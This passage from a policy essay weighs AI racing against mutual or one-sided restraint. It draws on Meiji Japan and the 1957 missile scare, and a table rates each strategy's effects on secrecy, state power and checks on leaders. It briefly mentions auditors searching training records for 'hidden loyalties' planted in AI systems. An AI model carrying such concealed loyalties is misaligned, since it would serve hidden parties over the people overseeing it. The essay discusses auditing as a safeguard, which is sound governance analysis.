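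Japan's experience in the nineteenth century supports part of this argument. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand access to Japanese ports, and by 1858 Japan had signed treaties that exempted foreigners from its courts and limited its tariffs. Rebels overthrew the shogun's government in 1868. The new rulers abolished more than 250 largely self-governing domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873, partly to make the country strong enough to resist the West.

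Centralization also brought Japan a constitution in 1889 and an elected parliament in 1890, so the political effects were mixed. Japan was decades behind in industry and weapons, a much larger gap than a short pause in AI would normally open. But a six-month gap would be more dangerous if AI progress had become several times faster. The United States kept its courts and its Congress when it feared a Soviet lead in missiles after 1957.

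### Four ways to compete or hold back

The table gives the likely effects on the preferred side. "Evidence" means something similar has happened, in history or in 2025 and 2026, even if racing was only part of the cause. "Argument" means the effect is a prediction.

| | Secrecy | State control | Checks on leaders | Concentration of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-out racing | Spreads and outlasts its purpose (evidence) | Grows through improvised orders (evidence) | Weaken, then partly recover (evidence) | Rises sharply if AI replaces soldiers and officials (argument) |
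| Competition with safeguards | Outsiders can find problems if they have access (evidence) | Grows through laws that companies can challenge (argument) | Hold better if courts and legislatures have frontier AI (argument) | Rises less while several developers stay close together (argument) |
| Mutual restraint | Falls for AI capabilities but rises for research methods (argument) | Grows over chips and researchers (argument) | Gain time to adapt, but leaders gain surveillance powers (argument) | Rises less at home, but two governments set the world's rules (argument) |
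| Restraint by one side alone | Falls at first, then rises if the rival pulls ahead (argument) | Stays low, then grows suddenly under foreign pressure (evidence) | Survive a scare (evidence), but perhaps not coercion (argument) | Stays lower at home unless panic leads to a takeover (argument) |

There is more evidence against all-out racing than against the other options, partly because countries have raced far more often than they have stopped. Mutual restraint might look worse if countries had thirty years of experience with inspections. But the most serious objection to all-out racing, that it concentrates control, also rests on argument rather than experience, because no country has yet replaced its soldiers and officials with AI.

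Safeguards adopted during a race would also make later restraint less dangerous. Auditors who can read training records to find hidden loyalties could also use them to find forbidden research. A legislature with its own frontier AI could check whether the executive was misusing its inspection powers. A country with both safeguards already in place would need fewer new powers to enforce a treaty.
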